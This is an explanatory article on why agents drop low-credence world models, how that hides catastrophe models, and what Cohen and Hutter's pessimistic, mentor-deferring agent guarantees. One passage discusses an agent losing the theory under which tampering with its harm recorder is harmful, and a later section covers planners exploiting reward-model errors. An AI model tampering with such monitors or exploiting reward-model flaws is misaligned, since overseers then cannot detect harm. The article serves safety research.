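# The Safety Cost of Dropping Unlikely World Models to Save Computation

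## What does it mean to drop a world model, and why do agents do it?

An agent, such as a robot or a forecasting program, rarely knows exactly how its surroundings work, so it holds a set of world models. Each model is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after each action it might take. Consulting every model before each decision takes more computation than most agents have, so designers drop the ones that look unlikely, which in planning under uncertainty is called pruning. The practice is old and mostly uncontroversial, but it becomes a safety question when the only model that predicts a disaster is among those dropped, because the agent then has no reason to avoid the action that leads to it.

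### A robot and a bridge

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge every day with a light load and has three world models of the bridge. In the *sound* model, the bridge carries any load, and 90% of light crossings are quiet. In the *loose* model, the bridge also carries any load, but its planks rattle, so only 30% of light crossings are quiet. In the *cracked* model, 90% of light crossings are quiet, as in the sound model, but a heavy load makes the bridge collapse.

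Before the first crossing, the robot has some credence in each model, called the prior. It then crosses, and the crossing is quiet. The likelihood of a model is the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products, so that the new credences, called the posterior, again sum to 1.

| World model | Prior | Likelihood of a quiet crossing | Product | Posterior |
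|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.594 | 0.825 |
| Loose | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| Cracked | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.720 | 1.000 |

The robot uses this posterior as its prior for the next crossing. Its credence in the cracked bridge has risen slightly, but only because its credence in the loose bridge has fallen. The odds of sound to cracked stay at 16.5 to 1 as long as the robot makes only light crossings, because both models assign the same probability to every such crossing.

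In the general definition from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a world model takes the entire history so far and the next action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Its posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probabilities it assigned to each observation and reward so far. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call much the same object a "theory" in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024).

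If the bridge collapses, the robot cannot get out of the river. The river is a trap, meaning a state that permanently destroys value and that the agent cannot leave. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two actions. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In a second, otherwise identical world, *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot safely find out by trying, because one try may trap it, and no algorithm does well in both worlds. To avoid the river, the robot therefore has to rely on its prior or on somebody who already knows the bridge.

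### Why agents cannot keep everything

Keeping three models takes almost no computation. But the class that Cohen and Hutter consider is countably infinite (roughly, every world model that a computer program could specify), so even the division in Bayes' rule cannot be exact, because the divisor is an infinite sum. Their algorithm examines models in descending order of prior weight. Multiplying by likelihoods can only shrink a weight, so a model further down the list can never end up with more than its prior, and at some point the unexamined models can no longer affect which ones are kept.

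Even a finite class can contain too many models to compute with. Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, counted the possible diagrams of which variable influences which. With only ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams.

Every model also needs an update whenever new data arrive. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (Onorante and Raftery, 2014) forecasts euro-area GDP by averaging over regressions. With J candidate explanatory variables there are 2ᴶ possible regressions, so T periods of data take about 2ᴶ × T estimations. For 25 variables and 45 periods, that is about 1.5 billion. Considering only 1,000 models at a time reduces the total to about one million by the paper's formula (the paper prints ten million, apparently by mistake).

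Planning multiplies the computation again. To pick an action, Cohen and Hutter's agent works through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon, and at each step uses every model it hasn't dropped. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are eight possibilities per step, so looking ten steps ahead means 8¹⁰ sequences, or about a billion.

Agents also drop world models for reasons other than saving computation. Kosoy's algorithm takes an action by itself only if the action looks safe under every hypothesis that still has positive credence. Otherwise it hands the decision to a mentor, a trusted adviser who knows how to avoid traps. Without a cut-off, a one-in-a-million hypothesis could force the agent to ask for help. Kosoy's stated reason for discarding such hypotheses is that the agent can then take calculated risks. Another reason is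 statistical. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) points out that many poorly fitting models can together hold a lot of credence, which makes the combined result unclear until there is an enormous amount of data.

### The rules for drawing the line

Pruning splits the models into a retained set, which the agent keeps using, and a discarded set. The discarded mass, written ε, is the total credence of the discarded models. The cut-off is the number that determines where the split falls.

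The weights w₁, w₂, … are the agent's credences in the models, from largest to smallest. *Exact inference for a class of non-linear hidden Markov models* (Kon Kam King, Papaspiliopoulos and Ruggiero, 2020) describes three rules for deciding which models to keep, and the advantage of each. A fixed count keeps the k likeliest models, which caps the computation. A fixed share keeps the fewest models that together reach some fraction β of the credence, which caps ε. A fixed minimum weight keeps every model with weight at least η, which doesn't require ranking the models first.

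A relative rule instead keeps a model if its weight is at least some fraction C of w₁, the weight of the best model. Bengio and colleagues add a variant that keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all likelier ones. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, this variant always keeps at least one model and only finitely many, even when the class is infinite.

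The table shows all five applied to the same eight weights: 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.045, 0.03 and 0.015. The last column shows them applied, with the same cut-offs, to a hundred models of equal weight.

| Rule | Keep model i if | Cut-off | Kept of the eight | ε for the eight | Kept of 100 equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | i ≤ k | k = 3 | 3 | 0.23 | 3 |
| Fraction of likelier models | wᵢ ≥ α(w₁ + … + wᵢ) | α = 0.08 | 4 | 0.15 | 12 |
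| Fixed share | w₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁ ≤ β | β = 0.90 | 5 | 0.09 | 91 |
| Relative to the best | wᵢ ≥ C·w₁ | C = 1/10 | 6 | 0.045 | 100 |
| Fixed minimum weight | wᵢ ≥ η | η = 0.02 | 7 | 0.015 | 0 |

The order of the rules in the table is an accident of the cut-offs; a stricter η or a looser k would reshuffle it. The last column is more telling. When the agent is very unsure, a fixed count throws away 97% of its credence without any sign that something is wrong, and the relative rule saves no computation at all. The minimum weight, which was the most generous rule on the eight models, now leaves the agent with nothing. (Kosoy, who uses a minimum weight, avoids this by taking η to be smaller than one over the number of hypotheses.)

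The savings are large in favourable conditions. Kon Kam King and colleagues studied how to track a hidden quantity through noisy observations. The exact answer is a weighted mixture that gains components with every observation, but the number of components that carry 95% or 99% of the weight stays roughly constant. Pruning the other components cut computing time by three orders of magnitude in one test problem and by four to five in another, and the results were still far more precise than those of the sampling method used for comparison.

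### Occam's window

The relative rule comes from statistics, where it is called Occam's window. Madigan and Raftery proposed it in a 1991 report, which they published under the same title in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1994. The statistician first discards every model whose posterior probability is less than one twentieth of the best model's and then, following Occam's razor, discards any model that has a lower posterior probability than a simpler model nested inside it.

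They chose one twentieth by analogy with the 5% significance level, but wrote that the right value depends on context. They cited a suggestion of one thousandth for forensic evidence in criminal cases, which would have a court keep hypotheses that an ordinary data analysis drops.

Madigan and Raftery also called the window "an exact solution based on the way science works" rather than a shortcut. They argued that models that predict the data far worse than their rivals are discredited, and that averaging over them misrepresents the real uncertainty. They acknowledged that the discarded models may have a large total credence even though each one has very little. In one regression problem they mention, it took hundreds of the 4,096 models to cover 90% of the posterior probability.

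The argument from discredit works only if a low posterior means that a model predicted the data badly. That is true in the 1991 report's examples, where all models start with equal credence, but not for an agent like the robot, whose prior is unequal. With a cut-off of one tenth, the cracked-bridge model falls outside the window (0.05 is less than a tenth of 0.825), even though it has predicted every crossing exactly as well as the sound-bridge model and its credence is low only because it started low.

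### How far a cut moves the probabilities

If the robot prunes by fixed share with β = 0.90, it drops cracked, because sound and loose together have a credence of 0.95. This makes ε 0.05. The two remaining credences no longer sum to 1, so the robot renormalises by dividing each by 0.95. Sound rises from 0.825 to 0.868 and loose from 0.125 to 0.132.

The usual measure of such a change is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Here the differences are 0.043, 0.007 and 0.050, which add up to 0.10, so the distance is 0.05, which is ε. The distance always equals ε because the dropped models lose a total weight of ε, and the retained models gain the same amount as their total rises from 1 − ε to 1. The absolute differences therefore sum to 2ε, and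 the distance is half of that.

The identity also appears in work on other truncated distributions. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves it for the weights that determine how much each piece of the input counts inside a language model, and *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators* (2025) proves it for a generative model with its low-density region removed. Dropping the items with the smallest weights is also optimal by this measure. *Labeled Random Finite Sets and the Bayes Multi-Target Tracking Filter* (2013), which covers radar-style tracking of several objects at once, establishes that discarding the components with the smallest weights minimises the sum of absolute differences.

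Dropping models with little weight seems safe because an agent's forecast is an average over its models. If the weights change by ε in total variation, the forecast probability of any event changes by at most ε, and so does the expected value of any plan whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A designer who discards models holding a thousandth of the total weight therefore seems to have changed nothing by more than a thousandth.

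That is correct for probabilities. But if payoffs range over a span of R, the error in expected value can reach ε × R, and R may be very large for an agent near a trap. The error is also spread unevenly over events. The cut lowers the robot's probability that a heavy load brings the bridge down from 0.05 (taking collapse as certain if the bridge is cracked) to exactly 0, so all of the permitted error falls on the event the robot most needed to know about.

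### Dropped for now, or dropped for good

In temporary pruning, an agent leaves a model out of its current decision but keeps track of it. Cohen and Hutter's agent does this by recomputing the retained set at each step from the posterior over the whole class. In permanent pruning, the agent sets the model's credence to zero, as Kosoy's algorithm does with every hypothesis that falls below η. No later evidence can bring the hypothesis back, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old credence by a likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero.

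Suppose the robot has dropped the cracked-bridge model at a credence of 0.05, and then an inspection camera shows a dark line along a girder. Such a line has probability 0.5 if the bridge is cracked and 0.01 otherwise. Under temporary pruning, credence in the cracked bridge rises to about 0.72 and the model returns to the retained set. Under permanent pruning, it stays at zero, and the robot keeps dividing its credence between the sound and loose models in the same proportions as before.

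Temporary pruning reduces the computation needed for planning, but the agent still has to keep the posterior of the pruned models up to date, or at least be able to work it out. Permanent pruning removes that work too, which is much of its appeal. Onorante and Raftery compromise by deleting models outright but also trying every neighbour of the surviving models in each period, meaning every regression with one variable more or one fewer, so that a deleted model can be "resurrected". This requires them to estimate each model again from the beginning of the data. The method also assumes that the relevant models change slowly, so a model that resembles none of the survivors cannot return in a single step.

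The methods described so far use posterior truncation, which cuts models from an explicit list of credences. Other methods drop models without such a list. Sampling draws a limited number of models at random, weighted by their credence; particle filters are the best-known example. Beam search builds hypotheses or plans piece by piece and extends only the few that score best at each stage. An ensemble is a collection of separate predictors that an agent consults together, and it loses models when a designer removes members. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble-Based Estimates of Solvation Free Energies* (2016), a chemistry paper, uses Occam's window to thin an ensemble, keeping the models whose score on a standard measure of fit and simplicity is within 6 points of the best. If two models start with equal credence, a 6-point gap means that one ends up with about twenty times the credence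 of the other, which is the same cut-off that Madigan and Raftery borrowed from significance testing.

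## When are the dropped models the ones that predict catastrophe?

Every method of pruning drops models with some total credence ε. The danger depends not only on ε but also on what those models predict about the action under consideration and how much is at stake. After its first quiet crossing, the robot could drop the loose-bridge model, which holds an eighth of its credence, and still load itself correctly, because that model differs from the sound-bridge model only in its predictions about rattling planks. But dropping the cracked-bridge model, which holds a twentieth of the credence, can put the robot in the river.

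### How much risk goes missing

Take one action, such as carrying a heavy load across the bridge. Let h_K be the probability of harm averaged over the retained models, and h_D the same average over the dropped models. With every model included, the risk is (1 − ε)h_K + εh_D. After pruning, the agent computes h_K instead, so pruning understates the risk by

ε(h_D − h_K).

The robot without its cracked-bridge model is the extreme case, because h_K is 0 and its estimate omits all of the risk. In a milder case, the retained models give a harm probability of 0.001, the dropped ones give 0.5, and ε is 0.01. The full risk is about 0.006, six times what the agent computes.

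The formula gives a negative value when the dropped models predict less risk than the kept ones. Pruning then makes the agent too cautious, so it does not always hide danger. When h_K is close to zero, though, pruning usually understates the risk, because almost any other model will predict a higher one.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument about scientific risk assessments. Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the chance of a hidden flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The arithmetic is the same for pruning, with the retained models in place of the sound argument and ε in place of the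 chance of a flaw.

Extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general, but reply that an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. They also point out that the correction is tiny in absolute terms, so it is only worth making when the stakes are high, such as when it adds a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths rather than of a house fire.

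An agent that prunes has an advantage over the reader of such a report, who has to guess how likely a flaw is and what would follow from it. The agent had both numbers before it dropped any models, at least if it had an explicit list of credences.

### When the cut reverses the decision

A missing risk does no damage unless it changes what the agent does. Suppose a risky action beats a safe alternative by g in the retained models and loses to it by L in the dropped ones, both on average. With all models included, the advantage of the risky action is (1 − ε)g − εL. The pruned calculation gives g, which is positive, so the agent goes ahead. That is the wrong choice whenever

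εL > (1 − ε)g,

or equivalently whenever ε is greater than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001, so discarding about one ten-thousandth of the credence is enough.

| Discarded mass ε | Advantage of the risky action, all models | Advantage after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −499.05 | +1 |
| 0.01 | −99.01 | +1 |
| 0.001 | −9.00 | +1 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 | +1 |
| 0.00001 | +0.90 | +1 |

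By the standards of statistics, keeping 99.9% of the credence is generous. Here it is ten times too coarse.

A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is plausible for an agent near a trap. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step, and a reward counts 0.9999 times as much for each step it is delayed. The agent's whole future is then worth up to 1/(1 − 0.9999), or 10,000 steps of full reward. An agent that falls into a trap that ends all reward loses about that much, while a shortcut might gain it a single step's reward.

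There is also a general limit on the damage. Let U_m(a) be the expected utility of action a under model m, and U_K(a) its average over the retained models. Let a* be the best action when all models count, and b the action that the pruned agent picks. The agent's regret, meaning the expected utility it gives up by choosing b, is

(1 − ε)[U_K(a*) − U_K(b)] + Σ w_m[U_m(a*) − U_m(b)],

where the sum runs over the dropped models and w_m is the credence in each. The first term is zero or negative, because b is the best action according to the retained models. In the sum, no bracket can exceed Δ, the largest utility gap between two actions in any dropped model, and the weights add up to ε. So the regret is at most εΔ. In the table's third row the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the actual regret is 9, so the bound isn't a loose one.

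How much safety the robot loses by dropping a model depends on the gap between the model's predicted outcomes for different actions, not on how bad those outcomes are. If a model predicts that an asteroid will destroy the town next week whatever the robot does, the gap is zero, and the robot can drop the model without losing any safety.

The bound is reassuring when Δ has a known ceiling and ε times that ceiling is small compared with what an ordinary decision is worth. If the worst a warehouse robot can do is break a $50 vase, an ε of 0.001 costs at most five cents per decision. But the choice of units can make the bound look better than it is. Cohen and Hutter follow the common practice of scaling all values to lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and an ε of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the maximum reward for one step is worth only 0.0001 on that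 scale. The bound therefore allows an expected loss of ten steps' reward, which could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything.

The bound also covers only one decision. If the robot crosses a thousand bridges, each with an independent 0.001 chance of collapsing, and prunes the model that predicts the collapse each time, the chance that at least one collapses is 63%.

### Models that no observation separates

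So far we have assumed that the dropped models are dangerous. A designer can't rely on experience to correct the problem, because even a true model may not gain credence as evidence comes in. A construction by Cohen and Hutter shows why.

A catastrophe model, μ_E, is defined using the true world model, μ, and an event E. Formally, E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and it happens when the history so far, together with the action just taken, belongs to the set. For the robot, E might be driving onto the bridge with a heavy load. μ_E gives the same probabilities as μ until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

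The ratio between the weights of the two models therefore stays fixed until E happens, as it did for the sound and cracked bridges:

w(μ_E | history) = c_E · w(μ | history), where c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).

In the bridge example, c_E is 0.04/0.66, or about 0.061. The robot's credence in the cracked-bridge model can rise as the loose-bridge model loses credence, but it can never exceed c_E/(1 + c_E), or about 0.057, because credences cannot add up to more than 1. With a minimum weight of 0.06, no number of light crossings will bring the cracked-bridge model into the retained set.

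In this construction μ is the truth and μ_E is a false alarm. If the bridge really is cracked, the roles are reversed, but the ratio is just as fixed, and the robot cannot find out which case it is in without driving the heavy load across. (The constant ratio is the main step in Cohen and Hutter's proof that an agent which plans for the worst case, and keeps enough models, probably never causes an unprecedented disaster.)

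Usually c_E is small, because agents of this kind favour simple models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, under which a theory's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. In the standard form, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also uses, each additional bit halves the prior. Writing down μ_E normally takes a description of μ, a description of E and an instruction to stop all reward. If the last two take b bits, c_E is roughly 2⁻ᵇ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20.

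In the earlier example, with g = 1, L = 10,000 and only μ and μ_E remaining, the catastrophe model should change the decision if c_E is above 1/10,000, which corresponds to at most 13 extra bits. Madigan and Raftery's cut-off of one twentieth drops the model at 5 bits. The cut-off therefore excludes any catastrophe that takes 5 to 13 bits to describe, even though it is likely enough to matter. Cohen and Hutter similarly conclude that their agent must retain a larger share of its credence the more complex E is.

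Thirteen bits is less than two typed characters. Describing most real disasters would take far more, unless the agent's model already contains the relevant concepts, such as load and strength. At stakes of 10,000 to 1, an agent with this prior is therefore right to ignore most individual catastrophe models.

Catastrophe models should also have low priors because one can be built for any event, such as the robot turning left on a Tuesday, and nearly all of them are false. Leike and Hutter show what happens when such a model has a high prior. For any policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of the credence to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. In one version, the agent's credence in this world is about 99% and stays there while the agent follows the policy, because nothing it observes counts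 against that world. The agent then sticks to the policy, however poor, unless it expects the policy to yield less than about 1% of the maximum reward.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration can alleviate this problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. But exploration only helps if the predicted hell isn't real, because an agent that tests a real one this way ends up in it.

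Evidence can even lower the credence of the correct model. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with a theory that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions and the ratio of their credences stays fixed. If a harmful event goes unrecorded, the data fit the second theory better and the first loses credence, "perhaps dramatically". An agent that prunes by credence could then drop the only theory under which tampering with the recorder is harmful.

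### Danger divided among many models

A single catastrophe model may deserve its low credence, but the credences of many such models can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.9 to a model in which the bridge carries any load. It gives credence 0.001 to each of a hundred models in which the bridge is cracked, and these differ in the exact load at which the bridge gives way. The planned load is heavier than all of these limits, so every cracked-bridge model predicts a collapse, and the agent's own credences imply a 10% risk.

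The next table applies the five pruning rules to this case. The last column shows what happens if the agent describes the same danger as a single model with credence 0.1.

| Rule | Cut-off | Variants kept | Risk after pruning | Risk if written as one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum weight | η = 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Relative to the best | C = 1/20 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Fraction of likelier models | α = 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
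| Fixed count | k = 10 | 9 | 1% | 10% |
| Fixed share | β = 0.95 | about 50 | about 5% | 10% |

The minimum weight deletes every model in which the bridge fails, even though half a percent looks strict. Keeping the top ten models leaves nine failure variants with a total weight of 0.009 out of 0.909, so the agent understates the risk about tenfold. Only the fixed share limits how much credence the agent can drop, and the agent still misses half of the risk. The bridge is the same in the last two columns, so the results differ only because of how finely the agent happens to describe the ways it can fail. Philosophers know this difficulty from arguments about how to divide up possibilities.

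A minimum weight does not usefully limit ε when there are many models. Suppose an agent has 1,000 models and a minimum of 0.0005, which satisfies Kosoy's requirement that the minimum be below one over the number of hypotheses. If one model has a weight just over a half and the other 999 are each just under the minimum, the agent would discard nearly half of its credence at once.

Splitting can also make the agent exaggerate danger. If it had a hundred slightly different sound-bridge models at 0.009 each and one cracked-bridge model at 0.1, a minimum weight of 0.05 would leave only the cracked-bridge model, and the robot would never carry a heavy load. But I-beams, bolts and foundations can each give way in many places and under many loads, while a model of a sound bridge has much less to specify. When there are more ways to fail than to succeed, pruning one model at a time tends to hide danger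 more often than it exaggerates it.

A prior that favours simplicity causes some of this splitting. Specifying one load limit out of a hundred takes about 6.6 bits, which reduces each variant's prior by a factor of a hundred. A light crossing has the same probability under every variant, so observing one later does not raise any variant's probability relative to the others and bring it above the cut-off.

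Adding up the credences of all models that predict harm from the action, before applying the cut-off, would solve the problem in this example. But the right grouping changes with the action. Variants that all predict a collapse under a very heavy load make different predictions about a moderate one.

### A planner looks where the model is wrong

An agent searches for the action with the highest estimated value, and this search favours actions whose value the agent has overestimated.

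Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten.

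*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are two standard deviations apart, the manager picks the best one 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.21 on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.05.

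The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse affects the estimate, which is too optimistic, and not the decision, so a disappointed manager may still have chosen well. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the projects, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Errors that raise every estimate equally don't change the choice either. The decision gets worse when some options have much larger errors than others, because the search then favors those options.

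Pruning creates errors of this uneven kind. Write U(a) for the value of plan a averaged over all models, and U_D(a) for its average over the dropped ones. Then

U_K(a) = U(a) + ε[U_K(a) − U_D(a)].

So a planner that maximises U_K maximises the real estimate plus a bonus, which is largest for plans that the dropped models rate much worse than the retained ones do. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior and choosing by the posterior average. An agent that averages over all its models already does this, and pruning partly undoes it.

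Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible routes, and ten of them cross the cracked bridge with a heavy load. If it picked a route at random, it would run into trouble 1% of the time. But the bridge is a shortcut, and without the cracked-bridge model the planner counts the time those ten routes save but not their risk, so it picks one of them every time. A designer who tested the pruned model on randomly chosen routes would find it correct for about 99% of them.

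An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows that a safety check can do well on average and still underestimate the risk of dangerous options. Their agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms whose payoffs depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and any payoff above a threshold makes the machine explode. At each step, the safety check takes the highest harm probability that any retained theory about the string assigns. When the cut-off was strict, so that few theories survived, this estimate was still usually at or above the true probability across all arms, but that was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low.

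The agent chose arms at random in that test, so a search for high payoffs did not contribute to the errors. In ordinary use, that search would make things worse, because the arms with the highest payoffs are also the ones that explode. Bengio and colleagues designed the task this way to imitate conflicts between profit and safety.

The most extreme cut keeps a single model. Standard ways of training neural networks can have this effect, as Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training may settle on either. If it settles on the harmless one, the estimated risk of harm drops from 50% to zero. They warn that an agent that optimises its plans against an overconfident model will find "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

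Researchers have measured the effect of widening the search in language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this using a small Llama model, with up to 512 answers per question, on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning problems). Accuracy rose at first as N increased and then fell.

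| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | Peak, with penalty | N = 512, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the program selecting more unusual answers as the number of candidates grows. These answers differ from those the reward model learned from and score well for reasons unrelated to being correct. The penalty in the last two columns lowers the scores of unusual answers. To measure how unusual an answer is, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used the size of its prediction error.

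The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the dataset used to train the small network, and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, a different kind of task. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked even better on BigBench-Hard, giving 22.1% at N = 512.

This experiment provides evidence about search rather than pruning, since it didn't involve dropping any world models. Its worst outcome was a wrong answer. But a single reward model is like a pruned set with only one model left, because it gives a score without showing where other reasonable models would disagree. The results suggest that an agent with a pruned set of models may become less safe as its planner gets stronger, even if the models stay the same.

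### When pruning does no harm

Many models can be dropped safely. Dropping a model does no harm if the action the agent chooses without it is also the best action under that model. Such a model contributes a zero or negative term to the regret formula, however much credence it has and however strange its other forecasts are. This is why the robot can drop the loose-bridge model when it decides how much to carry. To be sure that a cut is harmless, the agent generally has to evaluate its chosen action under the dropped models. This uses some of the computation it saved, but checking one finished plan takes much less computation than using every model throughout the search.

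A cut is also harmless on average if the errors it causes are unrelated to harm, so that h_D is about equal to h_K. This is a reasonable assumption for much of the statistical work where pruning developed. A GDP forecaster who drops a few thousand regressions makes some forecasts a little too high and others a little too low, and has no reason to expect that the dropped regressions are the ones that predict a crash. The assumption fails for catastrophe models like Cohen and Hutter's. These models matter because they predict a disaster, but they are dropped for the same reason, since describing the disaster takes extra bits and so lowers their credence.

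Dropping unlikely models is less dangerous when mistakes can be undone. If an overloaded bridge sags and the robot can back off, losing only five deliveries, then L is 5. With g still at 1, the cut has to discard more than a sixth of the credence before it makes the robot choose wrongly. The sagging is also strong evidence that the bridge is cracked, so an agent that still keeps track of the dropped model will avoid the mistake next time. Traps remove both protections, and Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. Designers can sometimes restore the protections from outside the agent. For example, a float and a tow rope would greatly reduce the robot's loss if the bridge turned out to be cracked, though the robot still couldn't tell beforehand whether it was.

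## What can a worst-case agent guarantee if it ignores its least likely models?

A robot that never carries a heavy load will never find out whether the bridge is cracked, so it needs a way to act safely while the doubt remains. One way is to rate each plan by how it would turn out under the least favourable model in the retained set, as a worst-case agent does. Such an agent leaves heavy loads behind for as long as the cracked-bridge model stays in the set, however little credence the model has. It loses this protection once the model is dropped, so its safety depends on where the cut-off lies.

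### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter define a worst-case agent that they call pessimistic. The value of a plan is its discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its credences and ranks its world models from most to least likely.
2. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their total credence exceeds a fixed share β. The discarded mass ε is therefore always below 1 − β.
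3. It finds the plan with the highest value under the least favourable retained model. That value, Y, is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world model at random according to its credences, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It then computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
5. It hands the decision to the mentor if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is 0. Otherwise it follows the plan from step 3.

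The robot plans to carry light loads because its retained set includes the cracked-bridge model. But in step 4 it usually draws the sound-bridge model, under which a mentor who carries heavy loads would earn more, so it sometimes asks the mentor. If the mentor takes a heavy load across and the bridge holds, the crossing refutes the cracked-bridge model. If the mentor knows that the bridge is cracked, the mentor leaves the heavy load behind, and the robot loses very little by asking.

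This agent would need to ignore its least likely models even with unlimited computation. For any action, a rich enough class contains a model that matches the true world until the agent takes that action and gives zero reward from then on. If the agent kept every model, each plan would have a worst-case value of 0, and the mentor would have to make every decision.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2, and in the long run the agent picks the better action more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, so a designer can't use them to work out how many questions the mentor will have to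 answer first.

### The guarantee and its proof

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. It uses the catastrophe model μ_E, which copies the true model μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model and c_E is the ratio w(μ_E)/w(μ). The product c_E · w(μ) is simply w(μ_E). So the chance of failure is at most 1 − β, the limit on what the agent may discard, divided by the prior weight of the catastrophe model.

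The proof begins with the case where μ_E is in the retained set. Any plan that immediately triggers E then has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, Y is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. In both cases, the agent does not itself choose to bring about E.

The agent always keeps μ_E while its credence in that model is above 1 − β, because the total credence of the models it discards never exceeds 1 − β. Until E happens, the credence in μ_E is c_E times the credence in the true model, μ. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the credence in μ falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower.

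Evidence can mislead, so the credence in the true model sometimes falls, but a large fall is unlikely. Suppose the bridge is sound. The robot starts with a credence of 0.66 in the sound-bridge model, whose inverse is 1.515. A quiet crossing, which has probability 0.9, raises the credence to 0.825 and lowers the inverse to 1.212. A rattling crossing, which has probability 0.1, lowers the credence to 0.236 and raises the inverse to 4.242. The expected inverse after the crossing is 0.9 × 1.212 + 0.1 × 4.242 = 1.515, the same as before it.

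A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. By Doob's inequality, a martingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. Otherwise a gambler could profit on average by buying it like a share and selling after a c-fold rise. The credence in the truth therefore has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its prior. Setting c to c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

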